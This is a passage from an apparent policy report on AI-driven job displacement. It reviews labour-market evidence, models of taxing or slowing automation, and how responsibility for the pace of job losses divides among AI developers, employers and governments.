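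They found no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations had about 89 at the end and the less exposed ones had 110, a gap of 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

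A year earlier, the shortfall was 15% by the same measure. The first version of the study emphasised a figure of 13%, but that calculation adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with 19% would exaggerate how much the shortfall has grown.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both more and less exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed ones, the opposite of what one would expect if employers were replacing existing staff. The gap was also larger in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks than where they mostly use it to help them work.

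It is still unclear how much of this is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment had grown about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to about 9 points when they adjusted for how many people in each occupation had been to college. It was 8 points, and no longer statistically significant, when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be hurting graduates in particular because it is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

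*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the new version, gives two reasons to suspect that AI has contributed to the gap between more and less exposed occupations. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it has gone beyond a reversal of the pandemic's effects. But the summary also warns that these occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys.

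Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) studied unemployment in *Labor market impacts of AI*, which their employer, Anthropic, published in March. They combined a list of the tasks in about 800 occupations, estimates of which tasks could be done at least twice as fast with AI, and data on what people use Claude for at work. They gave full weight to uses that automated a task and half weight to uses that assisted a person. By this measure, Claude covered 75% of a computer programmer's tasks. It covered only 33% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, although AI could in theory speed up 94% of them.

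They then used the US government's monthly household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks barely appeared in the Claude data. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The chance that someone aged 22 to 25 would start a job in an exposed occupation in a given month had fallen by about 14% since 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. In July McCrory updated the analysis with newer data and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, though hiring of young workers had weakened over the past year, according to Lichtenberg.

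The Budget Lab at Yale University studied whether the mix of occupations had changed. The researchers argued at Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They found a broadly stable labour market in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Lab also tracked how long people from exposed occupations stayed unemployed. In an update that Fortune (2026) covered in February, the Lab called the widespread anxiety about AI and jobs "largely speculative" so far.

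Newer data are more mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They thought the effects of AI might be clearest in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and more employers were using AI. But unemployment among these graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not show a significant increase either.

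In November, however, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing jobs faster. This appears to conflict with McCrory's result, possibly because Kaymak sorted occupations by what AI can do, while McCrory looked at what people use Claude to do.

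Even if Kaymak is right, AI would explain only part of the weak job market. Researchers at the Richmond Fed calculated that workers in highly exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the overall fall in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, while less exposed workers account for roughly half.

The pattern in France is similar. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively was about the same as at other firms.

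Layoff announcements are more worrying. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 28% of the 75,321 cuts they announced in November 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, put the AI total for the first eleven months at 142,393, up 160% from a year earlier. Many of November's cuts were at insurers and makers of consumer products, not just technology companies.

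These figures may overstate AI's role, since AI can be a convenient explanation for cuts. Total announced cuts for the year were also 41% lower than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Some of the plans are gradual; Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030.

So far, there is much better evidence of fewer openings for young people than of mass dismissals. This doesn't refute Amodei's five-year forecast, which runs until May 2030, but it offers little support for the faster end of his range. A developer can reasonably treat very large job losses as a serious possibility, but not as a certainty.

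### What should a developer do about a forecast that may be wrong?

People often have to take precautions against harms that will probably never happen. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that somebody is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

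Suppose a product has a 10% chance of putting 100,000 clerks out of work and costing each of them $60,000. The total loss would be $6 billion, so the expected loss is $600 million. If the developer could spend $5 million on a detailed public forecast that cut the loss by 2% by helping some clerks change jobs early, it should publish the forecast, because the expected saving would be $12 million. Delaying the product for a year would not be worthwhile if it cost the developer and its customers $1 billion, even if the delay prevented the whole loss. If the probability of the job losses rose to 25%, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion and the delay might be justified. But the delay would save much less if the same clerks lost their jobs a year later.

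Hand's formula, like the Kaldor-Hicks test, counts every dollar equally. Giving more weight to the clerk's losses would justify more precautions. With or without that extra weight, uncertainty is a poor excuse for skipping inexpensive precautions, such as publishing data on which tasks customers are automating.

In *AI Will Displace American Workers*, Frazier (2024) similarly argues that doubts about when and where AI will eliminate jobs do not excuse the US Congress from preparing. He compares AI with globalisation, whose supporters overestimated its benefits and underestimated how long the damage would last. In Galesburg, Illinois, which lost a Maytag factory in the early 2000s, median household income fell by 27% between 1999 and 2013. Frazier wants better government data on AI at work and an emergency fund for displaced workers, which taxes on AI developers might partly pay for.

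Waiting for clear evidence is also risky because it may arrive too late to slow some of the job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a rise of about one percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment relative to unexposed workers. It would miss a smaller rise, or one that affected all workers equally. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who co-wrote the Yale study, told Newton in *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that the transition is so early that it is hard to see much yet. A stable labour market today is therefore only weak evidence that it will still be stable in 2029.

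A developer could decide in advance what evidence would make it act. It might commit to delaying a product, or to paying into a retraining fund, if the shortfall among young workers passed 25% or unemployment in exposed occupations rose by one percentage point relative to other jobs. That way, it would make the decision before it knew how much money was at stake. The thresholds would have to allow for delays in the data, since even the quick ADP figures for June came out in August.

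They would also have to count people who were never hired. A graduate who cannot find a first job has no job to lose, so she has not been displaced and won't appear in any count of layoffs. The tax incentives for avoiding layoffs and the wage insurance that Amodei proposed in June would do little for her, although the strongest evidence of harm so far concerns people in her position.

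## Does the speed of job loss do harm of its own?

If AI will eventually take over the work of 100,000 insurance clerks, the case for spreading the losses over fifteen years depends on speed itself doing some of the harm. The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought it often does. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he wrote that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction", and that people can sometimes control the rate when they can't control the direction.

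Polanyi's main example was the enclosure of farmland in Tudor England. Lords fenced in open fields and common land, and many turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture because wool was profitable. Sheep need few workers, so families lost their work and often their homes. Polanyi still counted enclosure as economic progress, because the wool supplied a growing weaving industry that gave work to some of the people who had lost their land. How the displaced families fared in the meantime depended on whether new work appeared as fast as the old work vanished.

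From the 1490s to the 1640s, the English Crown tried to hold back enclosure. Later historians called its laws futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that a law that fails to stop a change may still slow it down, and he believed that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure.

Polanyi's argument is better than his evidence. He conceded that the laws against enclosure never seemed to obstruct it seriously. A lord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across his pasture, and lords often had their own servants on the juries. Polanyi didn't estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws. The enclosers also took, sometimes by force, land and houses that families had held by custom, so even Mill would have said that these families had a complaint against the enclosers.

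Stiglitz gave a more recent example in his foreword to the 2001 edition. Russia rushed from central planning to markets in the 1990s, before it had the laws and institutions that markets need. Its economy shrank by almost half, and the share of people living on less than four dollars a day rose from 2% to nearly 50%. But Russia also privatised its industries in a way that enriched a few oligarchs, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from speed.

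Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* describes Polanyi's idea as a comparison between the speed of economic change and the speed at which society adjusts to it. It adds that slowing the economy down has downsides too, which Polanyi's modern admirers often ignore. Economists have since measured how much people lose when the economy changes faster than they can adjust.

### What does losing a job cost?

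*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993), uses Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to compare the earnings of people who left sharply shrinking firms with those of similar workers who kept their jobs. Those who left had worked for the same employer for at least six years. Because their firms were shrinking, they were less likely to have lost their jobs for poor performance.

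The displaced workers' earnings began to fall behind before they left, dropped steeply when they left, and only partly recovered. About six years later, they were still earning roughly 25% less than they would have otherwise. For a clerk on $60,000, that would be $15,000 a year. Even those who found work at similar firms lost a lot. But these were long-serving workers, many of them from heavy industry during a bad decade for Pennsylvania. A clerk who has been in her job for two years would probably lose less.

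In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and Till von Wachter linked the Pennsylvania records to data on deaths. Among long-serving men, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100% higher than expected. If 3 in every 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, about 5 or 6 would die in the year after displacement. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later the men's death rate was still 10 to 15% higher than expected. If that increase lasted for life, men who lost their jobs at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average. The researchers found no sign that firms had dismissed their least healthy workers.

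Deaths after job loss are a problem for the view that a large enough grant makes up for losing jobs at any speed, since nobody can compensate a man who has died. Money might prevent some of these deaths, however, because death rates rose more among men who lost more of their earnings.

Neither study is directly about pace. If every clerk lost 25% of her pay no matter when her job ended, a slower schedule would postpone the harm and let some clerks retire first, but it would not otherwise help those who were dismissed.

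The most important evidence on pace comes from *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011), which used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years with their employer. It added up each man's lost earnings over the next twenty years, giving less weight to later years. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

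So a clerk on $60,000 would lose about $84,000 if dismissed in a good year and $168,000 in a bad one. If AI displaces people quickly enough to raise unemployment, each dismissal makes things worse for everyone else looking for work, as in the example of the hundred AI services.

The insurance clerks could not cause this by themselves. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so raising unemployment from 6 to 8% would take around 3.4 million more unemployed people. A much smaller number could have the same effect in one city, or among people who all want the same kind of job. Kaymak finds that unemployed people from exposed occupations are taking longer to find work, which suggests this could happen even while national unemployment is low.

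It is also unclear how well the comparison applies to AI. Unemployment was high in those bad years because of recessions, when customers and employers were spending less. If AI made the economy grow quickly, displaced workers might find jobs more easily than people did in 1982, even at the same unemployment rate.

### How quickly do people move to other work?

The reallocation rate is the share of workers in a declining occupation who move to other work each year. Suppose it is 4% for clerks. After one year, 96% of the original clerks are still there, and after five years about 82% (0.96⁵) are. It takes about 17 years for half of them to move.

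This is a realistic figure. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) estimated a rate of 2.7% a year for Americans in routine jobs such as clerical and factory work from the mid-1980s, and 1.8% for people whose industries faced new competition from China. They added 2% a year for older workers retiring and younger ones starting out in other occupations, for totals of 4.7% and 3.8%.

These rates are inferred from evidence that people who started out in the affected jobs were still earning less many years later, not from counts of people who changed jobs. Workers who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers. People in industries exposed to Chinese imports lost about half a year's pay in total between 1992 and 2007. These losses would have been much smaller if most of the workers had moved quickly to equally good jobs.

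At 4% a year, the difference between the two schedules for the insurance clerks is easy to work out:

| | All jobs cut in one year | Jobs cut evenly over fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who leave by themselves | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Clerks whom employers dismiss | 96,000 | 68,000 |
| Average dismissals per year | 96,000 | About 4,500 |

The slower schedule spares 28,000 clerks from being dismissed. But more than two-thirds of all the clerks still lose their jobs, so the main benefit is that they don't all look for work at once. Employers could avoid dismissals entirely by cutting only 4% of the remaining jobs each year and never replacing anyone who left. At that rate, half the clerks' jobs would still exist 17 years later.

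### Why tax a technology only for a while?

Lehr and Restrepo built a model to work out how much a government should slow such a change. At the start, workers in different occupations all earn the same wage. Then somebody invents a machine that can do the work in some of those occupations, and the machine gets cheaper over time.

Suppose a clerk earns $50,000, and software that does the same work now costs $40,000 a year. Employers will no longer pay a clerk more than the software costs, so her wage falls to $40,000. Wages in other occupations rise, because cheaper office work makes the whole economy more productive. Clerks would like to move to those occupations, but only a few manage it each year. Eventually they have all moved, and everyone is better off than before the software existed.

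In this model, only people who are waiting to move are harmed. If the software's price drops to $40,000 overnight, nearly all the clerks take the full pay cut. If it drops over twenty years, many of them leave before pay falls furthest, and the others have time to save.

The government can reduce clerks' losses by taxing the software. A 10% tax raises the software's cost to $44,000, and the clerk's wage rises to match. The government shares the revenue equally among everybody. The tax makes the economy a little less productive, because some employers keep using clerks where software would have been cheaper. But a small tax mostly deters employers who would have saved very little, while it helps every remaining clerk. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that some tax is worthwhile at first. As clerks leave, fewer people benefit from it, so the government should gradually reduce it to zero.

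They applied the model to two changes that had already happened in the United States:

| | Automation of routine jobs | Imports from China |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to affected workers without a tax | 1–3% | 9.5–12% |
| Gain to other workers without a tax | 8% | 0.6% |
| Best tax in the first decade or so | 7.5–10%, 1985–1995 | 5–10%, 1991–2000 |
| Earliest date for cutting it to 1% | 2020 | 2005 |
| Result for affected workers with the tax | Gain of up to 1% | Loss of less than 9% |

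The gains and losses are measured in lifetime spending, so a 3% loss is as bad as having 3% less to spend every year for life. The tax on automation would have reduced other workers' 8% gain by one or two percentage points. The tax on imports would have hardly reduced that gain, but would have left the affected workers with most of their losses.

The best tax on automation depends on whether workers can save and borrow, and under some assumptions about this it would start as high as 16%. When workers can save, the best policy is to keep the technology out almost completely for about five years and then introduce it gradually, so that they have time to save and look for other work before their pay falls. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a technology and promising to introduce it gradually, starting six years later.

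This does not mean that inventors should work more slowly. Lehr and Restrepo also calculated that if the technology had improved at half the speed, with no tax, people would have been worse off overall, by 0.42% for routine jobs and 0.05% for Chinese imports. Slower invention, like a tax, protects wages for a while, but it raises no revenue and makes the technology worse for everybody, including employers who would save a great deal by using it. If the government has already set the best tax, faster invention always helps.

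This model supports slowing the spread of a machine through the occupations it threatens, even while engineers keep improving it. A developer that slows its research is doing something quite different.

### Can automation be inefficiently fast?

Lehr and Restrepo's tax takes something from the winners to help the losers, so someone who cares only about the total might oppose it. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2025) make the stronger claim that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about equality.

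A displaced clerk might earn very little while she retrains and then earn a decent salary again. She would like to borrow against that future salary to pay her rent in the meantime, but few banks will lend against a job she doesn't have yet.

Suppose a worker needs money so badly that she would give up $15,000 in five years to have $10,000 today. An insurer that can borrow and lend at 5% a year would give up $10,000 today for anything over about $12,800 in five years. Both would gain if the insurer lent her $10,000 and she repaid $14,000 in five years, but she has no way to guarantee the repayment. So when the insurer decides how much to automate, it discounts its future costs and savings at 5% a year and ignores how much more she values money now.

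A tax on automation partly makes up for the missing deal by keeping the clerk's wages higher in the early years, when she most needs the money, though it leaves the economy with somewhat less automation later. This is an example of the inefficient price effects that Stiglitz and others identified.

Beraja and Zorzi prove that, in the simplest version of the model, a government that can both tax automation and influence how many workers move into other occupations can make displaced workers better off without making anybody else worse off. Influencing these moves matters because displaced workers push wages down in the occupations they enter.

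They then built a more realistic version, based on the American economy since 1980, in which the government can respond to automation only with the tax. This version includes unemployment benefits and income taxes, and about a third of people have almost no savings. Automation takes 16 years to reach half its eventual level without the tax and 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5 or 7% over ten years, and is close to zero by year 25.

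People in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their lifetime spending, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000 a year. At the same level of spending, workers in other occupations lose 0.19% ($95 a year), and people who start work later lose 0.08% ($40 a year). The overall gain is 0.20%.

*Inefficient Automation* estimates a gain of about 0.2% from delaying automation by several years, which is a small benefit for such a long delay. In the 2022 draft, the gain was about 4%, twenty times as large. The main argument survived the revision, but the size of the change is a good reason not to put much weight on the exact figure.

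The argument could be weaker for AI than for robots because, as Beraja and Zorzi point out, AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people, who can more easily borrow to get through a bad year. But they also found larger gains from slowing automation when wages in the affected occupations fell faster than they did after 1980. If AI cut clerks' wages within five years, clerks might gain much more from a delay than these figures show.

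### Would good insurance make delay unnecessary?

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the government would have no reason to tax the technology if it could identify everyone who lost out and pay them directly. Everybody could then benefit from rapid automation, and the clerks would have enough money to wait for another job.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone lost a job to a machine or would have lost it anyway. The United States has tried to make a similar distinction with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that payments from this programme rose by less than one cent for every dollar that workers lost. Disability benefits and other general programmes paid more, bringing the total to about ten cents per dollar.

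General benefits still reduce the need for delay. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that taxes and benefits already offset about 17% of an affected American worker's loss, or $3,400 of a $20,000 drop in pay. When they included this, the best taxes on automation were lower and ended sooner. But they found little reason to make general benefits much more generous, because most of the extra money would go to people automation had not hurt, and some recipients would work less.

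This last result depends on displaced workers being a small group. If AI displaced a third of the workforce, a general benefit would reach many more displaced workers, and insurance might be a better alternative to delay than it was for factory workers in the 1980s.

Beraja and Zorzi also considered topping up displaced workers' wages. The government would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation about $19,000 to help them as much as the tax on automation would, at a total cost of roughly $1.1 trillion. If it taxed other workers by the amount the slowdown would have cost them, it would still be $923 billion short. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. Slowing automation is the cheaper way to help in this model, but its advantage would shrink if displaced workers had another way to borrow, such as government loans that they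 repay only once their earnings recover.

### When does a slow decline make things worse?

When employers cut jobs more slowly than workers leave, they keep hiring people into an occupation that is going to disappear. Suppose there are 100,000 clerks and 4% leave every year, but employers cut only 2% of the jobs. Employers would have to hire 2,000 new clerks in the first year and about 18,000 over ten years.

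Taking a job that will later be automated is not always bad for young workers. A 22-year-old who works as a clerk for six years and then moves on may have benefited from the job. She has a much stronger complaint if she borrowed money for a course because steady hiring made the occupation look safe. Lehr and Restrepo's model leaves this problem out, because every new worker in it starts in an occupation that the technology doesn't threaten. A slow schedule is much safer if young people know about it, so a firm that slowed displacement without telling anyone why could do more harm than good.

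Delay can also discourage people from leaving their jobs, because the tax keeps clerks' wages up and gives them less reason to retrain. Lehr and Restrepo tested what would happen if the tax reduced workers' efforts to move to other work by 10, 20 or 50%. The best policy still began with a tax, but ended it sooner. In some versions, the best policy was to subsidise automation by 2020 to encourage the remaining workers to leave.

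A third risk is that people won't believe the schedule. In 1990, Colombia planned to reduce its protection against imports gradually. But officials worried that companies wouldn't adapt and that opponents would stop the reform halfway, so they made most of the cuts within two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that it would have been better to keep about a quarter of the original protection until 2000. The rapid cuts would have made sense only if about 20% of affected workers could move to other work each year, but the actual rate was nearer 3%.

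Their calculation leaves out the chance that opponents would have blocked a slower reform, which was one of the officials' main reasons for hurrying. Clerks might also ignore a ten-year plan to phase in AI if they expected a new government to extend the deadline. They would then be no better prepared for job loss in year ten, and customers would have waited longer for a cheaper service.

### What if there are no other jobs to move to?

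Both models assume that displaced workers have other jobs to move to. In Lehr and Restrepo's account of routine jobs, wages in the unaffected occupations rise by 11%, so a clerk has good reason to move. Delay helps her because it gives her time to reach a better job before her old one collapses.

AI might also take over the jobs that displaced workers retrain for. If a worker keeps her old job for three more years while training as a bookkeeper, and AI can do bookkeeping by the time she finishes, the delay has given her three more years of pay but no new career. The delay would still help a 58-year-old who could work until retirement, but a 25-year-old would mostly face the same problem later. If AI eventually did nearly all paid work, the best reason for going slowly would be to give governments time to set up another way for people to get an income.

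The models may also underestimate the harm of speed. Lehr and Restrepo's model has no unemployment. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, people who change occupation are out of work for about four months on average, regardless of how many others are looking for jobs. Neither model accounts for Davis and von Wachter's main finding, that losing a job costs far more when unemployment is high. Both models focus on people who already have jobs in the affected occupations, whereas the clearest sign of harm from AI so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people.

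*Optimal Gradualism* and *Inefficient Automation* both give the job of slowing displacement to the state, as Mill did. A government can tax every firm that automates, return the money to the public, and reduce the tax as workers move on. A developer controls only its own products. If it raises its price by 10%, the extra money goes to its shareholders unless the developer gives it away, and customers may buy from somebody else. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, have since asked how an AI firm that cared about workers should set its prices.

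## Who answers for the pace: developers, employers or governments?

Several decisions, including what price the developer charges, come between a new AI model and a clerk's dismissal. Suppose a developer releases a model in January. By June, a software company has used it to build a product for handling insurance claims. An insurer buys the product in September, tests it over the winter, and dismisses 40 of its 100 clerks the following June, 17 months after the model's release.

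| Decision | Who makes it | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do and when it goes on sale | Developer | Sets the earliest date for any job losses |
| Price and terms of use | Developer, and cloud companies that run the model | Affects how many employers would save money by automating |
| Turning the model into a tool for a particular job | Software company, or the developer itself | Affects which occupations lose work first |
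| Whether and when to buy | Adopter | Bunches job losses together or spreads them over years |
| Whether to dismiss staff, leave vacancies empty or take on more business | Adopter, sometimes after talks with a union | Determines who loses a job, and when |
| Rules on notice, severance pay and taxes | Government | Makes moving fast cheaper or dearer for everybody |

The developer has more control over when job losses start than over how quickly they follow one another. If it had released the model six months later, insurers might have dismissed the same clerks six months later, over the same length of time. The losses would be much more spread out if some insurers bought the product at once and others waited five years. But the developer can bring those purchases closer together by cutting its price or hiring a large sales team.

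An employer that blames a layoff on AI draws attention away from its own decisions. The political scientists Guisinger and Brutger argue that the explanations news reports give for layoffs, such as foreign competition or changing markets, affect whom the public holds responsible. This changes politicians' incentives.

### Does the buyer's free choice relieve the seller?

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when somebody freely and deliberately causes a harm, we usually trace it back to that person and no further. If a man buys an axe and chops down his neighbour's tree, we blame him and not the shop that sold it. A developer could similarly argue that when an insurer buys its software and dismisses clerks, the insurer is responsible for the dismissals.

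A participant in a Delphi study of AI experts made this argument. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered questions in three rounds from September to November 2025 and saw one another's anonymous answers between rounds; 214 completed all three. They rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 66 said they knew about inequality and worse employment, a category that includes automated jobs.

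Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most. People whom AI affects indirectly mostly received 2 or 3. These ranges cover the whole list of risks, so they don't show how the panel rated developers on job losses in particular. The experts also put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment by 2030 at 11%, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean financial losses above $100 billion. One participant objected that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose that much in a year without work, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

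The participant who defended suppliers wrote that dealing with lost jobs "is not the responsibility of an automation supplier". The participant argued that nobody should hold makers of solar cells responsible for coal miners' jobs, because looking after miners is up to mine owners, unions or governments. By the same reasoning, call-centre operators that adopt chatbots should protect or retrain their own staff.

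The call-centre example is better than the coal example. Companies that buy solar panels don't usually employ miners, and the mine owner is losing business too, so it may have no money to help its miners. A call-centre operator that installs a chatbot saves the wages of the people it dismisses, and can use some of that money to support them.

But some workers lose their jobs to AI without their employer saving any money. Suppose a translation agency closes because its clients have started using a chatbot. The agency has no savings to share with its translators, and the clients never employed them. If the chatbot's supplier owes them nothing either, the translators can turn only to the government.

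Employers that adopt AI may also have less choice than they seem to. If rival insurers automate and cut their prices by 10%, the last insurer still employing clerks may have to follow or close. Ravin Jesuthasan, the Mercer consultant, nevertheless told Dunham that "the burden of action is on the user". He expects more scrutiny of employers who say they are only keeping up with competitors.

Another participant in the Delphi study thought that "upstream" companies should do much more than users to limit AI's harms, and compared them with social media platforms that spread misinformation. This comparison doesn't fit job losses well, because a platform can remove a false post, but a developer can't tell from a letter about an insurance claim whether a clerk lost her job because AI wrote it.

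The ratings can't settle who should control the pace. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and did not ask about each separately. An expert might give developers a 5 because they ought to lead, because they have the skills, or because they contribute to the harm. Saeri and colleagues add that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not resolve them. They also think problems arising from market structure and income distribution call for competition policy and labour protections rather than technical safeguards in the models.

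### What if the seller advertises the product as a replacement for staff?

A developer can more easily attribute job losses to its customers' choices when its model has thousands of uses. An insurer might use Claude to answer emails, check contracts or train new clerks. In late 2024, however, the startup Artisan advertised its AI sales software on billboards in San Francisco with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". A customer who follows this advice still chooses freely, but is doing what the seller urged.

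This still doesn't show that the seller has done anything wrong. The law punishes people who encourage a crime, but employers can usually dismiss staff legally. If an insurer wrongs nobody by replacing its clerks, the seller hasn't contributed to a wrong.

The advertising matters more if the insurer acts badly, for example by dismissing people with twenty years' service overnight when it could easily have given them six months' notice. A supplier that promised immediate savings would have encouraged that haste.

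A developer's pricing may matter more than its advertising. Suppose CutStaff, the firm that advertises its software as a way to close the claims department, charges 30% of the wages an insurer saves in the first year. If the insurer dismisses a clerk on $60,000 immediately, CutStaff earns $18,000. If it keeps her for six months, CutStaff earns $9,000. The insurer dismisses the clerk, but CutStaff has chosen a fee that gives it a reason to push for speed. A flat yearly fee would remove this incentive.

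The company that built the underlying model is less directly involved. It may have sold CutStaff access to the model on the same terms it offers a hospital or a school. It has a weaker excuse once it knows what CutStaff sells, especially if it features CutStaff in its marketing.

### What does an employer owe when it closes a workplace?

In the 1980s, philosophers debated what American companies owed to workers and towns when they closed factories or moved them elsewhere. *Ethical Issues in Plant Relocation* (1982), by John Kavanagh, argued that a company considering such a move has four moral obligations:

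- Take account of the effects on employees and the community.
- Avoid the move if possible.
- Tell the people affected as soon as possible.
- Take active steps to soften the effects.

The case for these duties is strongest for long-serving staff. A clerk who has spent twenty years learning one insurer's systems may have turned down other jobs, and much of what she knows is useless elsewhere. The insurer has profited from her staying. Towns can become dependent in a similar way. *From Social Irresponsibility to Social Responsiveness* (1999) describes Kenosha, Wisconsin, a city of 72,000 where Chrysler took over a car plant in 1987. Chrysler employed 6,500 people there when it shocked the city by announcing that it would close the plant.

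Some supporters of restrictions thought the underlying problem was who owned the factories. The Heritage Foundation's *The Closing of Profitable Plants*, which opposed restrictions, quotes the economists Barry Bluestone and Bennett Harrison's complaint that workers neither own nor control much capital. In *Plant Relocations*, the philosopher David Schweickart asked what purpose capitalists serve, and took the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain as evidence that another economic model could work. If clerks owned their insurer, they could decide how quickly to introduce AI and would keep the savings.

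Opponents worried that restrictions on plant closings would trap businesses in places where they could no longer compete. McKenzie reports in *Plant Closings* that lawmakers in at least 21 states had introduced restrictive bills, and that some proposals would have made companies pay "restitution" to the communities they left. Such payments could discourage companies from opening factories in a town if they expect to pay for leaving it.

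The owner of a failing factory at least has the excuse that it can't keep going. *The Fourth Wave* (1999) argued that downsizing is often morally contentious, and noted that Xerox had announced 10,000 job cuts in a year when its profits rose 20%. Employers that adopt AI may often be in Xerox's position, with enough money to keep people on for longer but no need for their work.

*Plant closing ethics root in American law* (1990) traces the campaign for legal restrictions back to the early 1970s, when academics and activists began drafting proposals. The 60-day notice law that Congress passed in 1988 is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or WARN Act. The employers it covers must notify workers or their union, and state and local officials, in two main situations:

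- They close a site, or an operating unit within it, and at least 50 people there lose their jobs.
- They lay off at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if that is a third or more of the staff there.

An employer that breaks the law can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. The law makes exceptions for emergencies, including business circumstances that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. After several years of public warnings, an employer would struggle to use that exception for a planned switch to AI.

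The WARN Act covers only the third of Kavanagh's obligations. Employers don't have to avoid a closure, consider its effects or pay severance, and they can cut as many jobs as they like once the 60-day notice period is over. An insurer that closes a claims department of 100 people has to give notice, but federal law wouldn't require it from an insurer with 1,000 employees at one site that dismissed 300 of them, spread thinly across its departments. Employers also don't have to give notice to graduates they decide not to hire.

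### Which of these duties could a developer have?

Some of an employer's duties depend on its history with its staff. A developer has never hired the insurer's clerks, encouraged them to stay or profited from their twenty years of service, so it can't owe them loyalty or severance pay on those grounds. It also can't tell a clerk that her job will end on 1 March, because only the insurer knows that.

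Other duties don't depend on employing someone. Anyone who can foresee serious harm and easily reduce it has a reason to do so, and a developer can study the effects on a whole occupation without knowing any of the workers. A specific forecast of the tasks its next model will take over would serve the same purpose as the 60 days' layoff notice, and could come a year or more earlier.

Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* set out duties of this kind. The nonprofit, whose partners include technology companies and civil society groups, asks developers to commit publicly to disclosing severe labour market risks. It also asks them to assess effects on jobs early and often, with paid input from current workers and people who might enter the occupation. The plant-closing duties don't cover these potential entrants. Under the guidelines, a developer's failure to find an effective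 way to reduce a risk is a strong argument for changing its plans.

Partnership on AI puts most of the responsibility for sharing productivity gains with workers on adopters, because they have most of the power to do it. It encourages developers to require customers by contract to follow the guidelines. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) gives employers some responsibility for retraining, and suggests that governments expand tax credits to help them pay for it.

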